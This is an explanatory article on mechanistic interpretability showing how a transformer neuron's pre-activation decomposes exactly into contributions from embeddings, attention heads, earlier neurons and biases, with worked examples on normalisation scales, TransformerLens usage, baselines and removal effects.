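# Decomposing a neuron's pre-activation into contributions from earlier neurons, attention heads and tokens

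## What a neuron in a transformer reads

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, predicts the next word or word fragment of a text. Much of this computation happens in neurons, small units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and apply a simple nonlinear function to it. The weighted sum is the neuron's pre-activation. Because it is a sum, it can be split into contributions from each earlier part of the network that supplied some of it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work by examining their internals, use such splits to trace what made a neuron fire. What counts as an earlier part depends on how a transformer passes numbers from one component to the next.

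### The residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has long been a test case in interpretability, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to the configuration in *A Comparative Analysis of Distributed Training Strategies for GPT-2* (2024). For each token in the vocabulary, the model stores an embedding, a vector (a list) of 768 learned numbers. It starts by looking up the embedding of the token at each position in the text. GPT-2 then adds a second learned vector that depends only on the position. Two later model families, Meta's Llama and EleutherAI's Pythia, instead use rotary embeddings, which encode position during the attention calculation, so their starting vector depends only on the token.

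The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 Small. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron"). Neither part overwrites the vector at a position. Each computes something and adds its result on top:

stream after layer i = stream after layer i−1 + attention output of layer i + MLP output of layer i

The vector at any point is the running total of the embedding and everything the layers have added since. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this total the residual stream and made it central to their account of how transformers work. They acknowledged that much of the underlying mathematics was already known, but they added the practice of treating the stream as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez,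 Wu and colleagues (2026), still introduces transformers this way.

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times more neurons than dimensions have therefore written to the stream. The stream's individual coordinates also have no particular meaning, since one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Splitting a pre-activation by which component wrote what gives the same contributions however one rotates the space. Splitting it by coordinate would also give contributions that add up to the pre-activation, but they would change with the rotation and explain very little.

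Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. It consists of separate heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 Small. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to each one before it. These weights add up to one and are called the head's attention pattern. The head multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a learned matrix, takes the weighted average of the results, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at the current position. Textbooks usually describe the heads' results as joined end to end and multiplied by one big output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and summing, so each head adds its own identifiable vector to the stream.

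### Inside the MLP layer

The MLP layer works on one position at a time. In GPT-2 Small it has 3,072 neurons, and the same 3,072 operate at every position. Four items define a neuron: a read vector w, a bias b, a nonlinearity g and a write vector v. If y is the stream at that position after normalisation (explained below), then:

z = w · y + b

a = g(z)

The dot product w · y multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the stream points in the direction of the read vector. The number z is the pre-activation, and a is the activation. The neuron then adds a times v to the stream. An MLP layer's output is the sum of these additions over its neurons (plus, in some models, a constant vector), as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Some papers describe this arrangement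 as a memory, with read vectors as "keys" and write vectors as "values".

The pre-activation z and the activation a differ because of the nonlinearity. The simplest nonlinearity, ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged, maps large negative ones to nearly zero, and dips slightly below zero in between. The bias b shifts the point at which the neuron starts to fire. Llama has no biases, so b is zero for its neurons.

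Read and write vectors are fixed once training ends, so one can learn something from them without running the model. Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons whose write vector points nearly opposite to their read vector. When such a neuron fires, it subtracts from the stream roughly what it detected there. They took this as a hint that some neurons clear space for later layers, but did not establish it.

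Llama and many other recent models use gated neurons, which have two read vectors and so compute two weighted sums. The neuron puts one sum through a nonlinearity and multiplies the result by the other sum to get its activation. Each sum can be split into contributions, but the product complicates the analysis.

### Normalisation

Neurons do not read the raw stream. The stream tends to change in size as layers add to it, and to keep training stable the model rescales it before every read. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm, a method that Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) introduced in *Layer Normalization*. For a stream vector x, it subtracts the average μ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned offset β:

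LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Ba and colleagues originally normalised the neurons' weighted sums, after the weights had done their work. Transformers such as GPT-2 and Llama normalise the stream first and apply the weights afterwards, so all the neurons in a layer at a given position share the same μ and σ.

Llama uses a simpler method, RMSNorm. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the average did little good, and dropped it. What remains is division by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry:

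RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x)

"Root Mean Square Layer Normalization" reports that models trained about as well with RMSNorm as with LayerNorm, and ran 7% to 64% faster. When the entries of x average zero, the two methods divide by the same number.

The same neuron can have different pre-activations under LayerNorm and RMSNorm. For example, the four-entry stream x = (3, 1, −1, 1) has a mean of 1, a standard deviation of about 1.41 and a root mean square of about 1.73. With every gain set to 1 and every offset to 0, LayerNorm gives roughly (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) and RMSNorm gives roughly (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58). A neuron with read vector (1, 0, −1, 2) and bias −1 would then have a pre-activation of about 1.83 with LayerNorm and 2.46 with RMSNorm.

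Most of LayerNorm does not complicate splitting a pre-activation. The gain and offset are fixed numbers, and subtracting the average is a fixed linear operation, so Elhage and colleagues fold all three into the neighbouring weights. The gain and the centring go into the read vector and the offset goes into the bias, which leaves the neuron's output unchanged. The division cannot be folded in, because the model recomputes the divisor from the entire stream for every position of every input. This divisor, σ or RMS(x), is the normalisation scale. Any component that writes to the stream can change it, and so change the size of what the neuron reads from every other component. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* names this kind of entanglement as one of the ways normalisation hinders interpretability.

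### Sequential and parallel layers

Whether a neuron reads the attention heads in its own layer depends on the model. In the sequential layout, which GPT-2 and Llama use, the layer adds the heads' outputs to the stream before the MLP reads it. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the MLP's input in Llama as RMSNorm(x + u), where x is the stream entering the layer and u is the attention output.

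In the parallel layout, both parts read the stream as it stood at the start of the layer, and the model adds their outputs together afterwards. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, give the layer's output as

x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x))

with FF standing for the MLP. (They had meant to use one shared LayerNorm, and found the slip too far into training to restart.) The attraction is speed. They cite a 15% gain in training throughput from an earlier project, with similar learning curves early in training. Pythia, a suite of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters that EleutherAI built for research, has the parallel layout at every size. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), who describe the suite in *Pythia*, chose it for consistency even though the usual advice was against it in small models, and were surprised to find no loss of performance.

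GPT-2 Small and the 160-million-parameter Pythia model both have 12 layers of 12 heads, but a neuron in the fifth layer of GPT-2 Small reads the output of 60 heads, while its counterpart in Pythia reads 48. A first-layer Pythia neuron reads only the embedding of the token at its own position, so its pre-activation for a given token is the same in every text. First-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small also read the output of heads, and *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports hundreds of them that respond to the general character of the surrounding text.

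### Why anyone wants the split

Researchers usually try to find out what a neuron does by running a lot of text through the model and collecting the passages on which the neuron's activation is highest. These passages can strongly suggest what the neuron does, but they show only when it fires, not which part of the model made it fire. The neuron can fire on two passages on the list for quite different reasons.

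Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, found neurons that different attention heads activate in different contexts. They studied neurons whose write vector lines up with the embedding of one particular token, so that the neuron tends to fire when the model predicts that token. They ran 10,000 prompts through the model and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most strongly. On each of these prompts, they took the dot product of every head's output with the neuron's read vector and flagged the heads that scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. One neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes the word "number". One head drives it in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another drives it in phrases such as "mobile number" and "passport number". A list of the neuron's top passages would show its link to "number" but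 not which head drives it in each context.

Most of the cases Neo and colleagues studied are less clear. They had GPT-4 write an explanation of when each head was active and then predict, from the explanation alone, whether the head would be active on new prompts. The predictions scored 0.575 on average in GPT-2 Large, where guessing would score about 0.5. Their formula for scoring heads also includes heads in the neuron's own layer. This is correct for GPT-2, but in the Pythia models they also tested, the formula as written counts heads whose output is not part of the neuron's input.

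The split can also reveal neurons that a list would miss. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* uses the model's weights and a single sample text to estimate how certain first-layer heads behave. It then works out what the neurons respond to, including neurons that never fired on the sample.

Many neurons respond to several things that look unrelated to a human reader, which Barez and colleagues give as a main reason why the field has moved towards other units of analysis. Identifying the head behind a given firing may partly solve this problem, because it can distinguish two uses of one neuron, as with the "number" neuron. Newer evidence also suggests that neurons are better units than their reputation implies. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects. About 200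 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly when every other MLP neuron was fixed at its average value. Using the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the neurons' activations required about a hundred times as many units. The test covers four simple sentence patterns, so it provides little evidence about harder tasks.

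## The sum: how a pre-activation splits exactly

A pre-activation splits into contributions because the residual stream is a sum and the neuron applies a linear function to it, apart from one division. The split is exact, so on any input the contributions and the bias add up to the value the model computed, within rounding error.

### Deriving the split

Take one neuron at one token position, and let x be the stream its MLP layer reads there:

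x = e + (outputs of the heads) + (aⱼvⱼ for every earlier neuron j) + c

Here e is the embedding (plus the position vector in GPT-2), aⱼ and vⱼ are the activation and write vector of neuron j, and c is the sum of the constants that attention and MLP layers add regardless of the text. We treat all these terms the same way below, so we label them u₁, u₂ and so on, which shortens the formula to x = Σ uₖ.

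With LayerNorm written out in full, the neuron computes

z = w · (γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β) + b

As noted earlier, everything except the division by σ folds into the weights and the bias. The offset adds w · β to b, and the gain multiplies the entries of w. The subtraction of the mean moves across because, for any vector r, taking the mean out of x before the dot product r · x has the same effect as taking the mean out of r instead. Both give r · x minus the product of the two means and the number of entries. The folded read vector and bias are therefore

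ŵ = (γ ⊙ w) minus its own mean

b̂ = b + w · β

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) proves the same result by writing the subtraction as a matrix. The result also holds for the earlier LayerNorm example, with stream (3, 1, −1, 1), read vector (1, 0, −1, 2) and bias −1. Subtracting the read vector's mean of 0.5 from each entry gives ŵ = (0.5, −0.5, −1.5, 1.5). Its dot product with the raw stream is 4. Dividing by 1.41 and adding the bias gives 1.83, as before.

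With RMSNorm, ŵ is just γ ⊙ w, and b̂ is b. With s for the normalisation scale (σ or the root mean square), both cases come to

z = (ŵ · x) / s + b̂

Replacing x with Σ uₖ and multiplying out gives the split:

z = b̂ + Σ (ŵ · uₖ) / s

A component's contribution is its term in this sum, (ŵ · uₖ) / s. A component contributes a lot if it writes a large vector that points along the read vector, and a negative amount if its vector points the other way. Even a large vector contributes nothing if it is at right angles to the read vector.

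Some authors, such as Ferrando and colleagues, also fold in the division by holding σ constant and putting 1/σ into the same matrix as the gain and the centring. The contributions are the same, but the folded weights then apply only to one position in one input. Keeping s separate shows which part is a property of the neuron and which depends on the text.

The normalisation scale divides every contribution to a given neuron at a given position by the same number, so it cannot change their order. Barez and colleagues describe it as simply reweighting the components' contributions. Comparing contributions across neurons in different layers is harder because each layer has its own scale. Elhage and colleagues list this as the main drawback of treating normalisation this way.

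The formula has biases in two places. The constants in c are part of the stream, so the model divides them by s, and their contribution changes somewhat from input to input. The neuron's own bias b̂ is added after the division, so it is the same for every input.

Attention heads also contribute a less obvious constant. In GPT-2, each head adds a fixed bias vector to what it reads from every position, then takes a weighted average. Because the attention weights add up to one, the average contains exactly one copy of that vector, wherever the head attends. *Further Comments*, a documentation page for the interpretability library TransformerLens, concludes that this bias "has nothing to do with the head" and moves it into the attention layer's constants, which changes the head's contribution but not the total.

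### A worked example

Suppose a model has a four-entry stream and uses RMSNorm with every gain set to 1. Three components have written to the stream at the current position: the embedding, an attention head A and an earlier neuron N. The target neuron has read vector (1, 0, 1, 0) and bias −0.5.

The written vectors add up to (2, −2, 2, 2). Every entry squared is 4, so the mean square is 4 and the scale is 2.

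| Component | Written vector | Dot product with read vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −1, 0, 2) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Head A | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Neuron N | (1, −1, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | | | −0.5 |
| Pre-activation | | | 1.5 |

Computing the pre-activation directly gives the same answer. The normalised stream is (1, −1, 1, 1), its dot product with the read vector is 2, and adding the bias of −0.5 gives 1.5.

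Neuron N is active and has written a fairly large vector, but it contributes nothing to the target neuron's pre-activation. The target neuron reads the first and third entries, where N wrote 1 and −1, and these cancel.

One easy mistake is to normalise each written vector separately instead of dividing them all by the scale of the whole stream. The embedding has a root mean square of 1.22 and head A's output 1.5, so their contributions would become 0.82 and 2, and the total would be 2.32 instead of 1.5. Another mistake is to skip the normalisation, which gives contributions of 1, 3 and 0 and a total of 3.5 after the bias. The components are still in the right order, but the bias looks half as important as it is, and the numbers are not comparable with those from another position or text. *Further Comments* calls leaving out LayerNorm an acceptable approximation but recommends folding as the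 much better option.

### One sum, several partitions

The derivation does not depend on how finely we divide the residual stream. We can treat an MLP layer as a single component or list its 3,072 neurons. The layer's contribution is the sum of the neurons' contributions plus that of the layer's constant. An attention layer divides into heads in the same way.

A head's output can be split further by the positions it read from. The output is an average over those positions, so once the attention pattern is frozen, each position contributes its own vector. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) does this for one attention layer in a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Each step of the derivation splits the layer's output into more terms without changing the total. The output is written first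 as a sum over heads, then as a sum over heads and source positions. Finally, the stream at each source position is replaced with the sum of what lower layers wrote there.

In the worked example, suppose the text has two tokens and the target neuron is at position 2. Head A wrote (0, 0, 3, 0), of which (0, 1, 2, 0) came from position 1 and (0, −1, 1, 0) from position 2. Their contributions are 1 and 0.5, which add up to the head's 1.5. The same pre-activation now has three descriptions:

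| Partition | Contributions | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By component | Embedding 0.5, head A 1.5, neuron N 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| By component, with the head split | Embedding 0.5, A from position 1: 1, A from position 2: 0.5, neuron N 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| By position | Position 1: 1, position 2: 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

In the last row, position 2 collects the embedding, neuron N and what the head read from its own position. (These are source positions. The stream at a position may already mix information from several input tokens.)

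Contributions from different rows should not be added together, because they can overlap. Head A contributes 1.5 and position 1 contributes 1, but everything from position 1 arrived through head A, so the 1 is already included in the 1.5. Adding them gives 2.5, which is more than the total from all the components.

The choice of partition also affects which components look important. If two neurons in a layer contribute 3 and −3, the layer contributes nothing, and neither neuron would show up in a ranking of layers. A thousand neurons that contribute 0.002 each would not appear near the top of a ranking of neurons, even though their layer contributes 2. A statement such as "the largest contributor is head A" is therefore incomplete without the list of components that A was ranked against.

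Researchers have also applied both kinds of partition to whole vectors. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) writes a transformer's output vector as a sum of terms for the input, the MLP layers, the attention heads and the biases. *Why bother with geometry?* (2023) splits the same kind of vector by layer type and by token. Splitting a vector and then taking the dot product with ŵ gives the same contributions as splitting the pre-activation, so the same arithmetic applies to pre-activations. The rescaling is more complicated in models like BERT, one of the families that *How to Dissect a Muppet* covers. BERT normalises the stream after each addition, so an early term is divided many times before it reaches the output. In GPT-2 and Llama, a vector written to the stream stays there unscaled, and only the layer reading it divides it.

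The bias must also be either kept as a separate term or divided among the components. *Why bother with geometry?* keeps it separate, as the tables above do. *DecompX* (2023), a method for attributing a model's decisions to tokens, distributes all biases over the tokens, whereas two earlier methods had omitted LayerNorm's offset. Distributing the bias is convenient, but the resulting contributions depend on the rule for dividing it. Dividing the −0.5 of the worked example equally among the three components would give neuron N a contribution of −0.17, although N supplied nothing. Dividing it in proportion to the contributions would leave N at 0 and reduce head A to 1.125. No calculation can show which rule is correct, because the bias did not come from any of the components. Listing it separately avoids having to choose a rule.

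### How software computes the split

TransformerLens can do most of this automatically. It runs the model on a text and stores every component's output and every normalisation's scale. The function `get_full_resid_decomposition` then builds a table with one row for each head, each neuron, the token embedding, the position embedding and the accumulated layer biases. It can also subtract the mean from each row, if the model uses LayerNorm, and divide by the stored scale. The user takes the dot product of each row with the neuron's folded read vector. The table covers only what is in the stream, so the user adds the neuron's own bias b̂ at the end.

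For a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the table has 33,939 rows: 144 heads, 33,792 neurons and three others. Each row is a vector of 768 numbers, so one token position takes about 100 megabytes of memory at ordinary precision, and a text of a thousand tokens takes about 100 gigabytes. Taking the dot product of each write vector with the read vector first, then multiplying by the activation, reduces this to one number per neuron instead of 768. The function has an option for this.

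TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), an annotated copy of the code from June 2026, shows that the function assumes by default that the reader is an attention layer. For a neuron in GPT-2, the user has to ask for the MLP's input, or the table will omit the heads in the neuron's own layer and use the wrong scale. For Pythia, the default is correct because attention and the MLP read the same stream, and asking for the MLP's input would add heads that the neuron never reads.

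When a user combines the memory-saving option with normalisation, the code divides the rows for earlier neurons by the attention layer's scale, even if the user has asked for the MLP's input. It divides the other rows by the MLP's scale. These scales differ in GPT-2, so the contributions no longer add up to the pre-activation. It is safer to leave normalisation off, take the dot products with the folded read vector, and divide all the rows by the MLP's stored scale.

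A change of defaults in 2026 matters more, because it breaks code that used to be right. Older versions of TransformerLens folded LayerNorm into the weights whenever they loaded a model. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced that the new loader keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the processing. The normalisation step in the code handles only the mean and the scale, because it assumes the gain is already in the read vector. With unfolded weights, it therefore leaves out γ and β and gives the wrong contributions. The migration guide gives the command that restores the old behaviour. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, the library removed the old loader in September 2026.

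Folding also affects comparisons of weights made without running the model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* tested this on the composition score, a common measure of how strongly one head's weights connect to another's. The paper listed the 20 highest-scoring links for each of three kinds of connection between heads in GPT-2 Small, then folded and centred the weights, which leaves the model's output unchanged, and recomputed the lists. Only 16 of the 60 links appeared both times. Folding doesn't change contributions, because it rearranges the factors in ŵ · uₖ without changing the product.

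One simple test can catch all of these errors. The contributions plus b̂ should equal the pre-activation that the model computed and the software stored. A missing gain, a missing bias, an extra head or a wrong scale will almost always break this equality.

### Choosing a baseline

The contributions so far compare each component's output with zero, which is often a poor baseline. If head A contributes about 1.4 to the target neuron on every text, it acts like a bias. It makes the neuron easier to activate in general, but it cannot explain why the neuron is more active on this text than on another.

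Subtracting each contribution's average over a dataset separates the two. With some invented averages for the worked example:

| Component | Contribution here | Dataset mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Head A | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Neuron N | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bias | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The differences also add up exactly, to 0.7, the amount by which this pre-activation exceeds its average. Head A falls from first to last among the components. Neuron N has a raw contribution of zero but matters more than head A, because it usually lowers the target neuron's pre-activation and here it does not.

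The differences explain why this input is unusual for the neuron. The raw contributions are needed to explain why the neuron is above the level at which it fires, because the constant part counts towards that level as much as the rest does. A good report gives the constant part as a single number (0.8 here, including the bias) and lists the differences separately.

The mean depends on the dataset. One of the heads that Neo and colleagues found drives the "number" neuron in phrases such as "mobile number". Over general text, that head's contribution would probably have a low mean, so its difference from the mean on such a phrase would be large. If the dataset contained only sentences about telephones, the mean would include much of the head's contribution, and the difference would reflect only how one telephone sentence differs from another. The mean also depends on which positions are averaged.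 GPT-2's position embedding at a given position is the same vector in every text, so subtracting the mean at that position removes nearly all of its contribution, while subtracting the mean over all positions leaves some of it in.

There are also two ways to subtract a mean. Researchers can average the contributions, as in the table, or they can average the vectors that the component writes, subtract that average from the current vector, and compute the contribution of the difference using the current scale. The results differ slightly because the scale varies from text to text. Averaging the contributions gives a constant part that is the same for every text. Averaging the vectors removes fixed biases exactly, including those inside attention heads, so researchers who have folded their weights differently get the same answer. It also matches mean ablation, a common experiment that replaces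 a component's output with its average.

A single comparison text can serve as the baseline instead. If a neuron responds to "the keys are" and not to "the key is", subtracting the second text's contributions from the first's shows which components account for the difference. This works best when the two texts are the same length and differ in one respect, so that each position has a clear counterpart. Even then, a component that wrote the same vector both times can show a small difference, because the scale differs between the texts.

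### Accounting and forecasting

The statement "head A contributes 1.5" can mean that 1.5 of the neuron's pre-activation on this forward pass came from the vector that head A wrote. It can also be a prediction that the pre-activation would be 1.5 lower without head A. The derivation proves only the first claim.

The forecast would be correct if removing a component changed nothing else, but removal also changes the normalisation scale and can change the output of later components that read what the component wrote. Suppose that in the worked example head A is in a later layer than neuron N, and that head A's whole output of (0, 0, 3, 0) is a transformed copy of what N wrote. Removing N would then reduce head A's output to zero, and with the scale frozen the pre-activation would fall from 1.5 to 0, even though the split correctly gives N a contribution of 0.

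A contribution can also overstate the effect of removing a component. Later components sometimes compensate for the one removed, which is called the hydra effect. He et al. cite this as a reason to avoid removal experiments when tracing how a model works, and add that removal can put a model into states it never reaches in normal use. On this view, the decomposition is the better description because it concerns what the model did, not how it responds to damage. The argument is reasonable for questions about a single forward pass, but it doesn't support the claim that a neuron depends on a component, which is a claim about what would happen if the component were changed.

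*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* measured the gap between the two meanings for the model's output scores rather than for neurons. The same split applies to these scores because they are also read linearly from the normalised stream. For each head in GPT-2 Small, the paper compared the head's term in the sum with its measured direct effect on the scores, which excludes any influence through later components. The two differed, but the mismatch disappeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm, so normalisation was the whole cause.

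The same researchers then estimated influence by all routes using attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what would happen if an activation were replaced with its value from another prompt. They expected removing LayerNorm to improve the estimates, but it did not. They attribute most of the error to the other nonlinear parts of the model, in attention and the MLP layers. Freezing or removing the normalisation therefore helps predict a component's direct effect on a neuron, but helps much less in predicting its total effect by all routes.

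Nanda's *Attribution Patching* reports that straight-line estimates of a component's effect are decent for small components, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the entire residual stream. A contribution used as a forecast is also a straight-line estimate, so it is probably more reliable for a single head or neuron than for a whole layer, even though both contributions are equally exact as terms in the sum.

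Researchers can use contributions to choose which components to test, without relying on the forecast. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) splits pre-activations into contributions from embeddings, attention outputs and earlier neurons, and gives each component a relevance score. It then uses mean ablation, which can reveal misleading scores, to test whether a small set of high-scoring components is enough to determine the neuron's activation.

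## Holding the normalisation scale fixed

The decomposition divides each component's contribution by a scale that the component itself helped to set. Researchers usually deal with this by freezing the scale at the value it took on the actual input. He and colleagues point out that this makes normalisation linear without changing the result. The frozen scale causes errors only when researchers use it to predict the effect of removing a component, because the removal changes the actual scale.

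### Removing components from the worked example

In the worked example, the stream is (2, −2, 2, 2) and the scale is 2. The target neuron has read vector (1, 0, 1, 0), bias −0.5 and pre-activation 1.5. The table shows what happens when one component is removed, the other two write the same vectors as before, and the model recomputes the scale.

| Component removed | Its contribution | New scale | New pre-activation | Actual change |
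|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.95 | +0.45 |
| Head A | 1.5 | 1.80 | 0.05 | −1.45 |
| Neuron N | 0 | 1.94 | 1.57 | +0.07 |

Head A contributes 1.5 to the pre-activation, and removing it lowers the pre-activation by 1.45, close to what its contribution predicts. Neuron N contributes nothing, but removing it raises the pre-activation slightly, because the stream gets shorter and the model divides everything else by a smaller number. The embedding contributes 0.5, but removing it raises the pre-activation, so its contribution predicts a change with the wrong sign. The embedding makes up a large part of the stream's length and only a little of it lies along the read vector, so its main effect on this neuron is to shrink head A's contribution by increasing the number the model divides by.

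A short formula covers all three cases. Let c be the component's contribution, p the sum of all the contributions (the pre-activation without the bias b̂), s the old scale and s′ the new one. Removing the component changes the pre-activation by

−c + (s/s′ − 1)(p − c)

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) derived an equivalent formula for a model's output scores. The first term is the forecast, and the second is its error, which is the sum of the remaining contributions, p − c, multiplied by the proportion by which the new scale enlarges them. The error is about 0.05 for head A (0.5 × 0.11). For the embedding it is about 0.95 (1.5 × 0.63), which is more than enough to reverse the sign.

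The size of the error therefore depends little on the size of the component's own contribution. A component that contributes almost nothing can still shift the pre-activation if it wrote a long vector and the other contributions have a large sum. In real models, a single component is usually a much smaller part of the stream than in this example. Rushing and Nanda found that removing one last-layer head can shorten the stream by around 5%. If the remaining contributions sum to 2, the error is about 0.1, which is small compared with a head's contribution of 1.5 but about five times a contribution of 0.02.

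If researchers only want to know how removing one component changes the pre-activation while the others keep their outputs, they can avoid this error. They subtract the component's vector from the stream, then recompute the scale and the pre-activation. However, the separate effects no longer add up to the effect of removing all the components at once. The three removals in the table lower the pre-activation by 1.45, −0.45 and −0.07, which sum to 0.93. Removing all three components together leaves only the bias and lowers the pre-activation by 2, which equals the sum of the frozen contributions.

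### What gradients measure

Many tools score each component by multiplying the vector it wrote by the gradient, which measures how a pre-activation responds to a very small change in the stream. This gives the exact contributions if the scale is frozen, but not if the software also differentiates through the scale.

To see what, take the dot product of a component's vector with the whole stream and divide it by the stream's squared length. This is the component's share of the squared scale, and the shares add up to one. (With LayerNorm, one subtracts the mean from every vector first.) In the example the embedding's share is 0.5, head A's is 0.375 and neuron N's is 0.125. Without the freeze, the gradient gives each component the score

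c − (share × p)

The scores are −0.5 for the embedding, 0.75 for head A and −0.25 for neuron N. They always add up to zero, because doubling the whole stream also doubles the scale and leaves the neuron's pre-activation unchanged. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proves this for LayerNorm, apart from a small remainder due to the constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero. *Observable Propagation* (2023) gives the same result geometrically, with the true gradient equal to the frozen one with its component along the stream removed.

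Neither set of scores accurately predicts the effect of every removal. The unfrozen gradient gives −0.5 for the embedding, close to the true −0.45, but estimates head A's effect at only half its real size. The frozen contributions are nearly right for head A and wrong for the embedding, but only they add up to the quantity the researcher set out to explain.

### Rankings and comparisons

The scale cannot change the order of the contributions to one neuron at one position, but it can change the order of the removal effects, because each removal produces its own new scale. In the example, head A ranks first either way, but the embedding and neuron N swap ranks.

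Comparisons across positions or prompts are less safe. A component can write the same vector in two prompts and contribute twice as much in one of them, because the other components wrote less there. The effect is extreme at the first position of every text in GPT-2. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the stream there is nearly ten times as long as elsewhere, and that in GPT-2 Medium its length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in a single layer. A head that wrote the same vector at the first position and at a later one would contribute about a tenth as much at the first. That correctly describes what the neuron read, but it doesn't mean the head did less. Reporting the undivided dot product and the scale separately avoids this confusion.

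Averages over many prompts have the same problem. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, rank attention heads by how much they raise the score of the correct answer, without dividing by the normalisation scale. This can't affect the order of the heads within one prediction. But they average over many predictions, and dividing by the scale would give some predictions more weight than others, so the final ranking could change. Their ranking still finds heads that matter, since disabling the top 50 in Qwen3-8B reduced its score on a retrieval test from 0.401 to zero.

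### The error in GPT-2

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* measures the mismatch between heads' contributions and their direct effects. To make the LayerNorm-free models for this comparison, the researchers replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over a batch of text, and trained the model further to adapt. Replacing them all at once broke the model, so they replaced them one at a time, starting with those that feed the MLP layers. They also added a training penalty that kept the norm of the residual stream about the same at every position. GPT-2 Small needed 300 training steps and GPT-2 XL needed 800.

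They then ran 1,000 passages of 512 tokens through GPT-2 Small and measured each attention head's effect on the output score of the correct next token in two ways. They computed the head's contribution with the scale frozen, and they measured the actual change in the score when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and recomputed the scale. In the original model, the average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the actual effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The figure was 58% in a control model that had the extra training but kept its LayerNorm, so the extra training alone did not reduce the error. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was 0%.

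The 0% follows from algebra, since the two numbers are identical once the divisor is constant. The 49% is an empirical finding, and the error formula suggests why it is so high. An output score is the sum of everything in the stream, while each head supplies only a little of it. Rushing and Nanda note that a head's direct effect on a score counts as significant when it exceeds 1, while the scores of two tokens can differ by 10 or more. If removing a head changes the scale by 2%, a difference of 10 shifts by 0.2. Most heads have very little effect on most tokens, so a shift of that size could easily be half of that effect or more.

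The same error formula applies to a neuron's pre-activation, but the 49% is specific to output scores. A neuron's error depends on the ratio of its summed contributions to a typical single contribution, which may be lower than for output scores. But fewer components have written to the stream in early layers, so removing one probably changes the scale more.

The error should also be smaller when removing a single neuron, because one neuron usually contributes less to the stream than a head does. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared two measures of how three neurons in GPT-2 Small's second-to-last MLP layer affect the output. The first multiplied each neuron's output by the model's output matrix, and the second measured the neuron's direct effect by replacing its output. The results differed in magnitude but showed essentially the same pattern, which is reassuring, although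 the comparison covers only three neurons on one task.

### Models without LayerNorm

In a model without LayerNorm, the divisor is the same for every text and position, so contributions are comparable everywhere and predict direct effects exactly. Removing LayerNorm worsens performance only slightly. On a filtered test set, the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 models had a prediction loss 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best comparison model. However, the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 XL failed badly on a handful of unusual texts outside that set, where it was wildly overconfident. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalisation steps from a GPT-2-sized model with a different attention function, and the loss rose by only 0.0087.

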